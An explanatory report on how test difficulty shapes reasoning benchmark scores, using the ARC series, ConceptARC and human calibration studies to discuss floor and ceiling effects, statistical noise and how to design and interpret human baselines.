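# Can a Reasoning Benchmark Be Too Hard? What Test Difficulty Does to Scores, and How to Set It

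## How a benchmark score becomes evidence of progress

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers that researchers use to test and compare AI systems, mostly large language models. The problems require some inference, such as calculating in several steps, making a plan or finding a hidden rule. Researchers summarize each system's answers as one number, usually the percentage correct. Companies publish these percentages when they release a model, and journalists and policymakers use them to judge how fast the field is moving. The percentages are hard to interpret when the problems are too difficult, because good and bad systems all get close to zero and real improvements don't show up in the scores.

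*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as a dataset paired with a metric, which a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. To compute the metric, a tester gives the system each problem, checks the answer against a key, records a success or failure, and averages the results. In this report, a *task* is one such problem, scored on its own, though Raji and colleagues use the word for the whole kind of problem that a dataset represents. The *solve rate* is the share of attempts on a task, or of tasks in a set, that succeed.

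### The ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a good example of the format. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as a test for both people and machines. Each task shows the test-taker about three pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and must build the second, choosing its size and the colour of every cell.

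ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a small sample task with two-by-two grids. In each of its three examples, the input grid has one coloured cell, and that colour fills the whole output grid. The test input has a new colour in the bottom right corner, and a person sees at once that the answer is a full grid of that colour. A program could still get it wrong, because the coloured cell is on the left in all three examples, so the rule "copy the colour in the left column" fits them but fails the test. Real ARC tasks use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and more complex rules, such as sliding a red shape until it touches a blue one.

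Chollet allowed three tries per test grid and required an exact match, so a grid with one wrong cell earns no credit. The ARC score is the share of tasks solved. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) report in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* that the winning program in a 2020 competition solved 21% of 100 hidden tasks. They also worry that ARC may be too hard to reveal real progress. In December 2024, OpenAI's experimental model o3-preview reached 75%, and 87% with more computing power, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*. The benchmark now goes by that name because the ARC Prize foundation has released successors.

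### From a gap in scores to a gap in ability

Most readers would take the rise from 21% to 75% as progress. The reasoning behind that is simple but worth spelling out. A solve rate depends on the tasks as much as on the system, so a score of 21% means little alone. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the point that a model's score makes sense mainly next to the scores of other models. If two systems face the same tasks under the same conditions and one solves far more of them, the tasks cannot explain the difference, so the systems must. (The ARC comparison is looser than this ideal, because the two scores come from different hidden sets of 100 tasks.)

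Concluding that a model reasons better because it solves more of a benchmark's tasks assumes that those tasks represent reasoning in general. Raji and colleagues doubt that any finite dataset can do this, since developers tend to assemble tasks from whatever is at hand. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of which tested capabilities such as reasoning or knowledge. If those labels were a good guide to what the benchmarks measure, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. A system that gains ten points on a reasoning benchmark has probably improved at something, but the benchmark's label is weak evidence of what.

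The gap may also be luck. Miller treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a very large pool of similar tasks. A different draw would have produced a slightly different score, and the *standard error* gives the typical size of that wobble. For a solve rate $p$ on $n$ tasks it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a system solves 20% of 100 tasks, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 100} = 0.04$, or 4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the system's solve rate on the whole pool could plausibly be from 12% to 28%.

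Now suppose a rival scores 28% on the same tasks. Its standard error is 4.5 points, and the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{4^2 + 4.5^2}$, about 6 points. The 8-point lead is only 1.3 standard errors, short of the customary two. Miller recommends comparing the systems task by task, because they tend to succeed on the same tasks and the variation they share cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error drops to 4.3 points, and the lead is still slightly less than two standard errors. With 1,000 tasks instead of 100, the same lead would be more than four standard errors even without the task-by-task comparison.

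Detecting a small lead takes far more tasks than that. With a few thousand tasks, a two-point gap is often noise, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software package for such comparisons. The uncertainty is greater when tasks come in groups. On a reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The formula accounts only for random variation in which tasks are sampled. If the developers chose an unrepresentative set, adding more tasks of the same kind shrinks the standard error without bringing the score closer to the ability they meant to measure.

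### Floor and ceiling

A test's difficulty limits how large the gap between two systems' scores can be. Here are the scores of three invented systems on three invented sets of 100 tasks each.

| System | Easy set | Medium set | Very hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 97% | 18% | 0% |
| Middling | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| Strong | 100% | 82% | 3% |

The same three systems appear in every column, but the strong one leads the weak one by 64 points on the medium set and by only 3 on each of the others. The easy set has a *ceiling*, where systems solve nearly every task and their scores barely differ. The very hard set has a *floor*, where they fail nearly every task. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that the three systems are about equally weak, and would miss that one of them solves more than four times as many medium tasks as another.

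The standard error shrinks as scores approach zero, which can give a false sense of precision. The strong system's error is about 4 points on the medium set and under 2 on the very hard one. But its lead shrinks much faster, so it falls from nearly twelve standard errors to fewer than two. Two identical systems that each solve 1.5% of very hard tasks in the long run would finish three or more tasks apart on such a set about one time in seven. At a score of exactly zero, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain, but a system that solves 3% of such tasks in the long run will score zero on 100 of them about one time in twenty.

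AI models scored at or near zero on ARC-AGI-2, ARC's successor, when it came out in spring 2025. The technology news site eWeek listed an average of 60% for a panel of more than 400 people and between 0% and 1.3% for six models. OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1% at a cost of $200 per task, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3% for less than a cent per task. Each ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set has 120 tasks, so 1.3% is only one or two tasks, and the two scores are too close to rank the models.

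*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest score the benchmark seems to permit. If the top models merely cluster together, perhaps at a low score, it calls the benchmark stagnated, and it warns against reading a low cluster as a solved problem. The paper's numerical index cannot distinguish the two cases, because it compares the best model's lead over the fifth-best with the expected noise and approaches 1 as the lead vanishes. The ARC-AGI-2 launch scores give an index of about 0.87, which falls in the "high saturation" band although the models had solved almost none of the tasks.

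So the main result from Akhtar and colleagues, that 29 of 60 benchmarks show high or very high saturation, counts benchmarks with scores stuck near the top together with any stuck near the bottom. It also depends on a cautious assumption about noise, which treats a benchmark of 10,000 tasks as if it had 100. The ordering of the benchmarks is more reliable than the count, because when Akhtar and colleagues dropped that assumption, the order hardly changed but fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band.

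### Four things that "hard" can mean

People who call a benchmark too hard may mean that few people can solve its tasks, that the tasks take people a long time, that few models can solve them, or that they require rare knowledge. These properties often occur together and are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others.

*Few people solve it.* *The Shared Word* (Van Noord and Voors, 2026) has 200 test puzzles built from Dutch words with several meanings. The clues in one puzzle are a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a profession. The answer is *advocaat*, which is the coach's surname, the drink and the Dutch word for a lawyer. Native speakers solved between 49.5% and 61% of the puzzles, and on 43 puzzles all three people who tried them failed. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of those 43. The curators had removed puzzles with obscure clues, so rare knowledge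 was not the main obstacle. But three attempts are weak evidence of a puzzle's difficulty. If every puzzle were equally hard, about 19 of the 200 would go unsolved by chance, so some of the 43 are probably puzzles of ordinary difficulty that three people happened to miss.

A task can take people a long time without requiring much reasoning. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks separately for reasoning, knowledge and volume, which is the time a competent person needs, however easy the work. Marking 2,000 simple geography exercises, for example, takes more than 16 hours but little thought. Volume can still lower a solve rate. If a system gets a simple addition right 95% of the time, and a task consists of ten additions with credit only if all are correct, the solve rate falls to about 60% ($0.95^{10}$),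 even though none of the additions is harder.

If you live 50 metres from a car wash, you still have to drive there, because the car needs to be there. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions like this, with distracting numbers and an unstated obstacle. The best of twelve models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight did so less than 30% of the time. These figures overstate the weakness, because Wu and colleagues reworded questions until a strong model failed and kept the versions that made it fail, and because newer models have since appeared. When asked again without the misleading framing, the models mostly showed the relevant common sense, so Wu and colleagues describe the failure as one of "elicitation, not competence".

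Moskvichev and colleagues wrote ARC-style puzzles, simpler than the originals, around 16 basic concepts such as "inside and outside", and gave them to 415 people and to OpenAI's GPT-4. Depending on the concept, people averaged 83% to 97% and GPT-4 averaged 3% to 33%. ARC Prize looks for such gaps, and the design principle in its *ARC-AGI Series* is "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI".

*It needs rare knowledge.* Zhou and colleagues put the major schools of Sanskrit poetics at the top of their knowledge scale. A specialist can name them in a minute with almost no reasoning, but almost no one else can name them. The researchers found that models' knowledge scores depended mostly on model size, while reasoning scores rose in models that work through a problem step by step before answering. A "reasoning" benchmark full of obscure facts may therefore favour larger models. Research mathematics can require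 both rare knowledge and reasoning, as in FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician who worked on its hardest tier says that one sample problem requires such specialised number theory that most mathematicians could not make sense of the question.

Problems that are hard for people are not always hard for models. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) compared human difficulty labels with model failure rates on two sets of mathematics problems and found rank correlations of 0.35 and 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of models, using item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing. On most of their six datasets, these estimates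 had little or no relation to human measures such as school grade and answer length. Those measures are crude stand-ins for how many people fail a task, so the true disagreement may be smaller than these results suggest. Even so, a test builder cannot tell from human ratings where the floor for models will be.

A 1% score therefore has two possible explanations. The system may be unable to reason in the way the tasks require, or it may be much better than its predecessor on a test too hard to show the difference. How can a reader tell which is the case?

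## Deciding whether a very hard test suits the purpose

Whether a score of 1% is a problem depends on what the test is for. A developer comparing this month's model with last month's can't tell from two scores of 1% whether the model improved. A safety team checking whether a model could carry out a cyberattack may find the same scores reassuring. So anyone who builds or judges a benchmark first has to decide what the score should detect. Four purposes cover most cases.

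| What the score should detect | Difficulty it calls for | What a score near zero means |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | A wide spread, from tasks that today's systems solve to tasks that only much better ones could | The easy end of the spread is missing |
| The ranking of current systems | Tasks that these systems solve about half the time | The systems could be in any order |
| The crossing of a threshold | Tasks about as hard as the ability in question, and no harder | The system is probably below the threshold |
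| The arrival of a new kind of ability | Tasks that someone can solve, but that existing methods fail however far developers scale them up | The ability has not arrived, unless something else blocks the system |

Tasks of middling difficulty are best for ranking systems because a difference in ability changes the score most on those tasks. The *odds* of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the simplest model from educational testing, a given improvement in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. If that factor is 1.5, a system that solved 50% of the tasks on one test now solves 60%, while its score on a harder test rises from 2% to 3%. With 1,000 tasks in each test, the first gain is more than four standard errors and the second is less than one and a half.

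A single set of tasks rarely serves all four purposes. Scores on a test that ranks this year's systems well may reach the ceiling next year, and a test meant to detect a new ability cannot rank systems until some start to pass it. Much of the disagreement over ARC comes from people wanting to use it for different purposes.

### An easier version of ARC

Moskvichev and colleagues argued in 2023 that many ARC puzzles are difficult even for people, and that the whole set might be so hard for machines that scores would not show real progress. They also objected that ARC does not vary any single idea systematically, so a program that solves one puzzle about counting may have found a trick that works only on that puzzle.

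They built ConceptARC, an easier set of ARC-style puzzles, to fix both problems. It covers 16 concepts, with 10 tasks per concept and three test inputs per task, for a total of 480 test inputs. The tasks for each concept look very different from each other. In one task about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape. In another, the solver keeps only the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid, and the solver copies both halves if they match and only the left half if they don't. A trick might work on one of these tasks, but someone who gets most of them right has probably understood sameness.

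The researchers recruited 482 people through two online platforms. They dropped 55 who gave empty or nonsensical explanations of their answers and 12 who failed at least two of three very simple check puzzles, which left 415. These exclusions are sensible, though they probably raise the human score a little. Each participant saw about 17 test inputs, all from different tasks, in a session of about 45 minutes. Nearly every input went to at least eight people.

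Three machine solvers took the same test. Two were the first- and second-place programs from the 2020 ARC competition, which search for a sequence of hand-written grid operations that turns each example input into its output. The first-place program had 142 operations to choose from, and the second-place program had 50. The third solver was GPT-4, which received the grids as text. People and machines both had three guesses per test input.

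| Solver | Original ARC (100 hidden tasks) | ConceptARC, average over concepts | ConceptARC, worst and best concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 91% | 83%, 97% |
| First-place program | 21% | 51% | 23%, 77% |
| Second-place program | 19% | 28% | 3%, 57% |
| GPT-4 | not tested | 19% | 3%, 33% |

People exceeded 80% on every concept, while GPT-4 stayed below 30% on 15 of the 16. People and programs also made different kinds of mistakes. One participant correctly copied an object into a blue rectangle but then deleted the original, a slip by someone who had understood the puzzle. The first-place program's answer to the same puzzle showed no evidence of a concept of copying.

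The two competition programs were 2 points apart on the original tasks and about 23 on ConceptARC. Moskvichev and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of the original set had hidden a real difference between the programs.

### Did difficulty hide the gap?

The 2-point lead on the original tasks could easily be noise, since the difference has a standard error of nearly 6 points. Together the two programs solved about 31 of the 100 tasks, so they probably had no more than 9 in common. That leaves roughly 12 tasks that only the first program solved and 10 that only the second solved, a split that chance could easily produce. The gap on ConceptARC is very unlikely to be chance, because it is more than seven standard errors if all 480 test inputs count separately, and still more than four if the three inputs of each task count as one.

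But the two sets differ in more than difficulty. The 16 concepts Moskvichev and colleagues chose may happen to suit the first program's larger stock of operations. The scoring differs too, because the original competition gave credit for a task only if the program solved every test input, while ConceptARC counts each input separately.

The odds model gives a rough estimate of how much of the shrinkage in the gap is due to difficulty. On ConceptARC, the first program's odds of success were about 2.7 times the second's. If ConceptARC were simply an easier ARC, the same ratio should hold on the original tasks. The first program solved 21% of those, so the second should have solved about 9%, a gap of 12 points. The actual gap was 2 points. Difficulty therefore accounts for perhaps half of the shrinkage, and content, scoring and luck for the rest.

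A cleaner experiment would keep the content the same and change only the difficulty. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) came close in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the 16 concepts and used it to make 1,600 tasks with ten test inputs each. Two small models, which they had trained on the tasks' own examples, answered 17.6% and 7.4% of the test inputs correctly. When the researchers gave credit only for tasks with all ten answers right, the scores fell to 2% and 0.1%. The stricter scoring reduced the gap between the models from ten points to less than two, although the tasks and answers were the same. With 1,600 tasks the gap is still visible, at about 32 tasks against 2. On a 100-task benchmark it would be 2 against 0, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

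The effect that worried Moskvichev and colleagues is real, but it is strongest when scores are close to zero. When scores are higher, a test can get much harder and still rank models in a similar order. Mondorf and colleagues also ran eight larger models on both sets. Their average score was 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new tasks, but their order was similar.

Easy tasks also show where a system's ability runs out. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) report in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* that language models had scored only about 10% to 12% on samples of the original ARC tasks. When they gave GPT-4 fuller instructions and a solved example, its ConceptARC score rose to 33%. GPT-4 solved 69% of the 48 simplest puzzles, which had served as attention checks for people, while the first-place program solved 81% and people solved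 95%. The ARC scores alone could not have shown that GPT-4 handled the simplest versions of these concepts fairly well but failed more often as the puzzles became more complicated.

### The case for a long floor

The ARC Prize foundation wants its tests to find what AI cannot do, so it welcomes low scores. When it launched ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) contrasted its "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI" principle with other benchmarks, which it said test "PhD++" skills, meaning specialised knowledge or abilities beyond those of most people. Puzzles that people find fairly easy and AI systems cannot solve expose gaps that do not close when developers just train bigger models. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, "I don't need to be told that AI is smarter than me". He finds it more interesting that a model can pass graduate exams and still fail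 puzzles an average person can do.

On this view, years of scores near zero are informative. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* (2026) that developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024. Over roughly the same period, the ARC score of OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-3 to 5% for GPT-4o, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Then o3-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, reached 76%. ARC Prize concluded that ARC detects such breakthroughs "in a way that saturated or less demanding benchmarks cannot".

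The larger models scored barely higher, which suggests that scale alone was not enough. A comparison from March 2025 supports this. GPT-4.5, a very large model that answers without working through the problem first, scored 10% on ARC-AGI-1, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 35%. However, OpenAI had trained o3-preview on three quarters of ARC's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

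The claim that only a very hard test could have detected the change is weaker, because scores also rose on ConceptARC, a much easier test. GPT-4 solved 33% of its test inputs with three guesses in 2023, and o3, which OpenAI released later, solved 77% with one guess.

A sudden rise in scores can also be mistaken for a new ability. The table below treats the weak, middling and strong systems from the earlier invented example as the first three generations of one system, and adds three more. Each generation improves on the last by the same amount, with odds of success on every task about 4.5 times as high.

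| Generation | Medium test | Very hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 1% |
| 3 | 82% | 3% |
| 4 | 95% | 12% |
| 5 | 99% | 38% |
| 6 | 100% | 73% |

On the very hard test, the score barely changes for three generations, then rises from 12% to 73% in two. On the medium test, fast early progress seems to stall after the third generation, although the pace of improvement never changed. A new ability would produce a long floor followed by a jump, but steady improvement also produces this pattern when a test starts out far too hard. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher needs easier tasks on which earlier systems score above the floor, or a comparison between different kinds of system from the same time, such as GPT-4.5 and o3-mini.

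A jump in scores is also weak evidence of a new ability if old methods can solve the tasks. Chollet and colleagues pooled all the entries to the 2020 competition and found that together they had solved 49% of the hidden tasks, although the winner had solved only 21%. Most of these solutions came from brute-force search through possible programs, which was not considered reasoning. When the foundation built the evaluation sets for ARC-AGI-2, it removed the tasks that the 2020 entries had solved.

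Designers who look for tasks that current systems fail will almost inevitably get low scores at launch, so those scores are less impressive than they look. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the aim of the series as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and people, a target that moves as AI improves. How long scores stay low despite serious effort is better evidence. The best systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, in March 2026, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up later that year.

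The foundation has moved some way towards the 2023 criticism. One stated goal of ARC-AGI-2 is a wider "signal bandwidth", meaning tasks that span a range of difficulty so that scores separate systems better. Chollet and colleagues also advise against treating scores below 5% as meaningful, which on 120 tasks means fewer than six solved. In May 2025, seven systems that had scored between 17% and 56% on ARC-AGI-1 all scored between 0.9% and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. o3-mini and o3, which were 18 points apart on the older test, tied at 3.0%. The test could still show when a system gained a new ability, but it was nearly useless for ranking the systems available that spring.

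### Tests that people hope a model will fail

Some very hard tests are meant to warn of danger. A company or regulator may want to know whether a model can do something harmful, such as breaking into a well-defended network, and have no need to rank models that are far from being able to do it. For this purpose, a score at the floor is good news. If a model fails all 100 tasks in such a test, its long-run solve rate on tasks of that kind is probably below 3%.

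A low score is reassuring only if the test tasks are no harder than the harmful job. Suppose the job takes five steps, the test tasks take twenty, and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will solve about 12% of the test tasks ($0.9^{20}$) but complete the real job about 59% of the time ($0.9^{5}$). Extra difficulty makes the model look safer than it is, so it is a mistake to make a safety test as demanding as possible. A test that is too easy raises false alarms, which are also a problem but are easier to discover.

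A low solve rate may also be less reassuring if failure has few consequences. A model that succeeds on 3% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in 50 attempts about 78% of the time. Whether that matters depends on the harm. An attacker can often rerun a password-guessing program without penalty, but a failed physical attack may rule out another attempt.

A pass mark is also a threshold, and chance can put a system on the wrong side of it. ARC Prize offered $700,000 to the first team whose system solved 85% of ARC-AGI-2's 120 private tasks within a limit on computing power. A system that solves 82% of such tasks in the long run would reach that mark by luck nearly one time in four. A test with a pass mark therefore needs enough tasks to separate systems just above the mark from those just below it.

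Expert-level tests, such as the research problems in FrontierMath, serve a different purpose from ARC. A test of whether AI can do research mathematics needs problems as hard as research, not puzzles that anyone can solve. Kamradt's complaint about "PhD++" tests is fair when people read a high score as general intelligence, but it has less force when they only want to know whether the model can do the expert's work. A low score on an expert test is harder to interpret, because the model may lack rare knowledge, the ability to reason with it, or both. It is fair evidence that the model cannot yet do the work unaided, but poor evidence about its reasoning in general.

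### Right answers from the wrong rule

Easier tests have a weakness too, and it showed up on ConceptARC. Beger, Yi and colleagues in Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute (*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, 2025) gave its 480 test inputs to three reasoning models (o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4). Each model had one guess per input and had to state the rule in words along with the output grid. When the grids were given as text, with a digit for each colour, o3 got up to 77% right. People got 73% right on their first guess and 91% with three guesses.

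The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that appeared least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This rule fits all the examples and happened to give the right answer, but it relies on the arbitrary digits that stand for colours, so it would fail if someone renumbered them. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended rule of this sort or a plainly wrong one, compared with about 7% for people. Without those grids, o3 had both the intended idea and the right answer on about 55% of the test inputs.

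The figure for o3 is fairly reliable. Four annotators independently sorted a sample of the rules and agreed on about 85% of them, and the models' grids followed from their stated rules in more than 90% of the cases checked. The comparison with people is less reliable. The researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers, because the rules were missing or unclear. If all of those were unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw coloured pictures, so they had no digits to exploit.

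When the models saw pictures too, accuracy instead understated how often they found the intended idea. The best score for o3 fell to 29%, although 40% of its rules captured that idea. It often worked out what to do but drew the grid wrongly.

Simple puzzles may be especially easy to solve with accidental rules, because many rules can fit a small grid with few objects. Beger and colleagues say the original ARC tasks may be less open to such shortcuts, but their preliminary test suggests that harder puzzles can be open to them too. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the public tasks from both ARC benchmarks. Its score fell from about 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from about 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that the model had overfitted to the usual digits, though the symbols may simply be harder for it to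 read.

Using more test inputs per puzzle partly solves the problem of accidental rules, since a rule that works by accident is unlikely to work on ten inputs. In the 1,600-task set from Mondorf and colleagues, which has ten test inputs per task, the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the inputs. It got at least one input right on 93% of the tasks but all ten right on only 23%. Faulty puzzles cannot explain most of those failures, because on 69% of the tasks every input was solved by at least one model. But requiring all ten correct answers also left the two small models with scores at or near zero, so a builder who scores this way will need easier puzzles to measure weaker systems.

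## Measuring how hard tasks are for people

ARC Prize describes its puzzles as easy for people, but Moskvichev and colleagues thought many of the original ones were hard. Researchers can measure how hard tasks are for people with a *human calibration study*, in which they give the tasks to a group of people under fixed conditions and record how many solve each one. The group's performance is a *human baseline*, which readers use to judge models' scores.

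A human baseline means little unless readers know how people were tested, and benchmark papers often leave this out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks that test models on images. Only 49 report a human baseline, and just one of those states a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lists what a reader needs to know, including how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources participants could use and how their test differed from the model's.

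### Designing the study

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of the original ARC puzzles, had to deal with most of the problems that a benchmark builder will meet. It covered all 800 public puzzles, half from ARC's training set and half from its harder evaluation set. The 1,729 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay. Each person solved a tutorial puzzle, passed a short quiz on the instructions and then got five random puzzles, with three tries at each. After every try they learned whether the answer was right.

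Benchmark builders need to test the people their claim is about, whether those are ordinary adults or doctors. Screening for skill changes whom the baseline represents. *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* tested 25 Mechanical Turk workers on visual pattern puzzles and accepted only those with an approval rating above 95% and the site's "Masters" status. Its result describes well-rated workers, who may be better at puzzles than the average adult. Occupation may matter less. When Chollet and colleagues tested ARC-AGI-2 on 407 people, they found no clear link between performance and profession, programming skill, mathematical background or experience with puzzles.

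Pay affects effort, and bonuses can distort it. LeGris and colleagues paid people $10 for a session of under half an hour, plus $1 if they had solved and adequately described a randomly chosen puzzle. ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation paid about $130 for 90 minutes on ARC-AGI-3, its set of interactive games, plus $5 for each game a person completed. A few people raced through the games and abandoned hard ones to look for easy ones. The foundation thought they had misunderstood the bonus and excluded their sessions.

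A time limit should be long enough that few people reach it, unless the benchmark is also meant to measure speed. In the ARC-AGI-3 study, testers prompted people to stop after 20 minutes on a game and cut them off after 30. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, so most failed attempts ended long before the limit. Some of those failures probably reflect a lack of patience as much as a lack of ability.

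People's scores depend on how many tries they get. On the ARC evaluation puzzles, people averaged 47.8% with one try, 60.2% with two and 64.2% with three. The score of a model that gets two tries should therefore be compared with the 60.2%. If the model has to submit both answers at once, the comparison still favours people, who knew their first answer was wrong before they gave a second.

Attention checks catch people who click at random. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* asked 2,570 workers to sort small photographs into ten categories, with an unmistakable photograph after every 20, and removed the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these checks right. The ConceptARC study removed a much larger share, 67 of 482. People who are trying can still get hard puzzles wrong, so the checks have to be separate, very easy tasks. Researchers should also set the rules for exclusion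 before they see any scores, since removing weak performers afterwards raises the baseline.

Participants who quit are a bigger problem than those who cheat. About a quarter of the participants in the evaluation half of H-ARC left before finishing their five puzzles, perhaps because the puzzles were hard. LeGris and colleagues therefore calculated how much the missing answers could change the average score of 64.2%. It would fall to 55.9% if the people who left would have failed all their remaining puzzles, and rise to 68.9% if they would have solved them all, though neither extreme is realistic.

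H-ARC gave each puzzle to about ten to twelve people, which is enough to estimate the average solve rate across all puzzles well, but not the solve rate of any one puzzle. If five out of ten people solve a puzzle, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Narrowing that range to 10 percentage points on either side of the estimate takes nearly 100 people per puzzle.

The last choice is which statistic to report. For 98.8% of the H-ARC evaluation puzzles, at least one person found the solution, while the average score was 64.2%. The higher number combines the successes of people who solved different puzzles, so the fair comparison is with the combined results of many AI systems, such as all the 2020 competition entries. The average, along with the solve rate of each task, is better for comparison with a single model.

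### Was ARC hard for people?

In *Fast and flexible*, Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) ran the first study of people on ARC. They picked 40 training puzzles at random from those with one test input and an answer grid of at most 15 by 15 cells. Their 95 participants tried ten puzzles each. Puzzles that depended on logic, rotations or flips tended to be hardest, and those with simple colour changes were easiest. On the hardest puzzle, 38% of people succeeded.

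The table compares this study with the later ones.

| Study | Puzzles | People | Tries and time | Average solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 40 ARC training puzzles | 95, about 24 per puzzle | Three tries, no time limit | 84% |
| LeGris and colleagues | 400 ARC training puzzles | 783, about 12 per puzzle | Three tries, no limit per puzzle | 76% |
| LeGris and colleagues | 400 ARC evaluation puzzles | 946, about 10 per puzzle | Three tries, no limit per puzzle | 64% |
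| Chollet and colleagues | 100 hidden ARC puzzles | 2 | — | 97% and 98% |
| Chollet and colleagues | ARC-AGI-2 | 407, two to ten per puzzle | 90-minute sessions | 66% of attempts, 75% averaged by puzzle |
| ARC Prize Foundation | 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games | At least 10 per game | One try, up to 30 minutes | 42% of attempts |

Scores fell from 84% to 76% because Johnson and colleagues left out puzzles with large answer grids, and then to 64% because the evaluation set is harder than the training set. The 97% and 98% scored by the two testers seem hard to reconcile with these results, especially as Chollet and colleagues say that ARC's hidden puzzles have generally proved harder than its public evaluation puzzles.

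Differences between people explain much of this gap. If every participant had the same 64% chance on each evaluation puzzle, about 11% of them would solve all five ($0.64^5$) and fewer than 1% would solve none. But 34% solved every puzzle they tried and 17% solved none. Dropouts explain part of this spread, because someone who tries only one puzzle must score either 0% or 100%. Even so, the crowd must have included many people who found the puzzles fairly easy and many who found them very hard or barely tried. Two capable and motivated testers could well score 97%. Their scores are good evidence that the hidden puzzles are solvable by people, but very weak evidence of what most people can do.

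The H-ARC data mostly support the claim by Moskvichev and colleagues that many ARC puzzles are hard even for people. Solve rates on the evaluation puzzles have a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, and a little over a third of the variance is what chance would produce with ten people per puzzle. If the true solve rates roughly follow a bell curve, about one in five evaluation puzzles is too hard for most people to solve, even with three tries. On the easier ConceptARC, people solved 91% of the test inputs with the same number of tries.

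But people's average score of 64% on ARC was well above the floor and left plenty of room to tell strong solvers from weak ones. Nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person in a group of about ten. The puzzles were hard for people, but not nearly hard enough to explain the winning program's 21% in 2020, which was low because the program was weak.

The human average on ARC-AGI-2 also depends on which puzzles are included and how they are weighted. People succeeded in 62% of all attempts on candidate test grids, including those from puzzles the designers later dropped. For the finished benchmark, Chollet and colleagues report 66% averaged over attempts and 75% averaged over puzzles. News reports at its launch gave 60%. A model that scores 65% could therefore be above or below the human average, depending on which figure its developer uses.

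### What "100% solvable by humans" means

The ARC Prize Foundation says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3. It includes a game only if at least two people, working independently, completed every level on their first encounter with it. About ten members of the public in San Francisco tested each candidate game. The foundation reports 458 participants in its data release and 486 in its technical paper.

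The foundation has published 342 recorded attempts at the 25 public games, and 145 of them (42%) ended in a solve. All ten people who tried the easiest game completed it, as did two of the 14 who tried the hardest. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players succeeded. The private games are harder for people as well as for AI, so the average human solve rate on them is probably below 42%.

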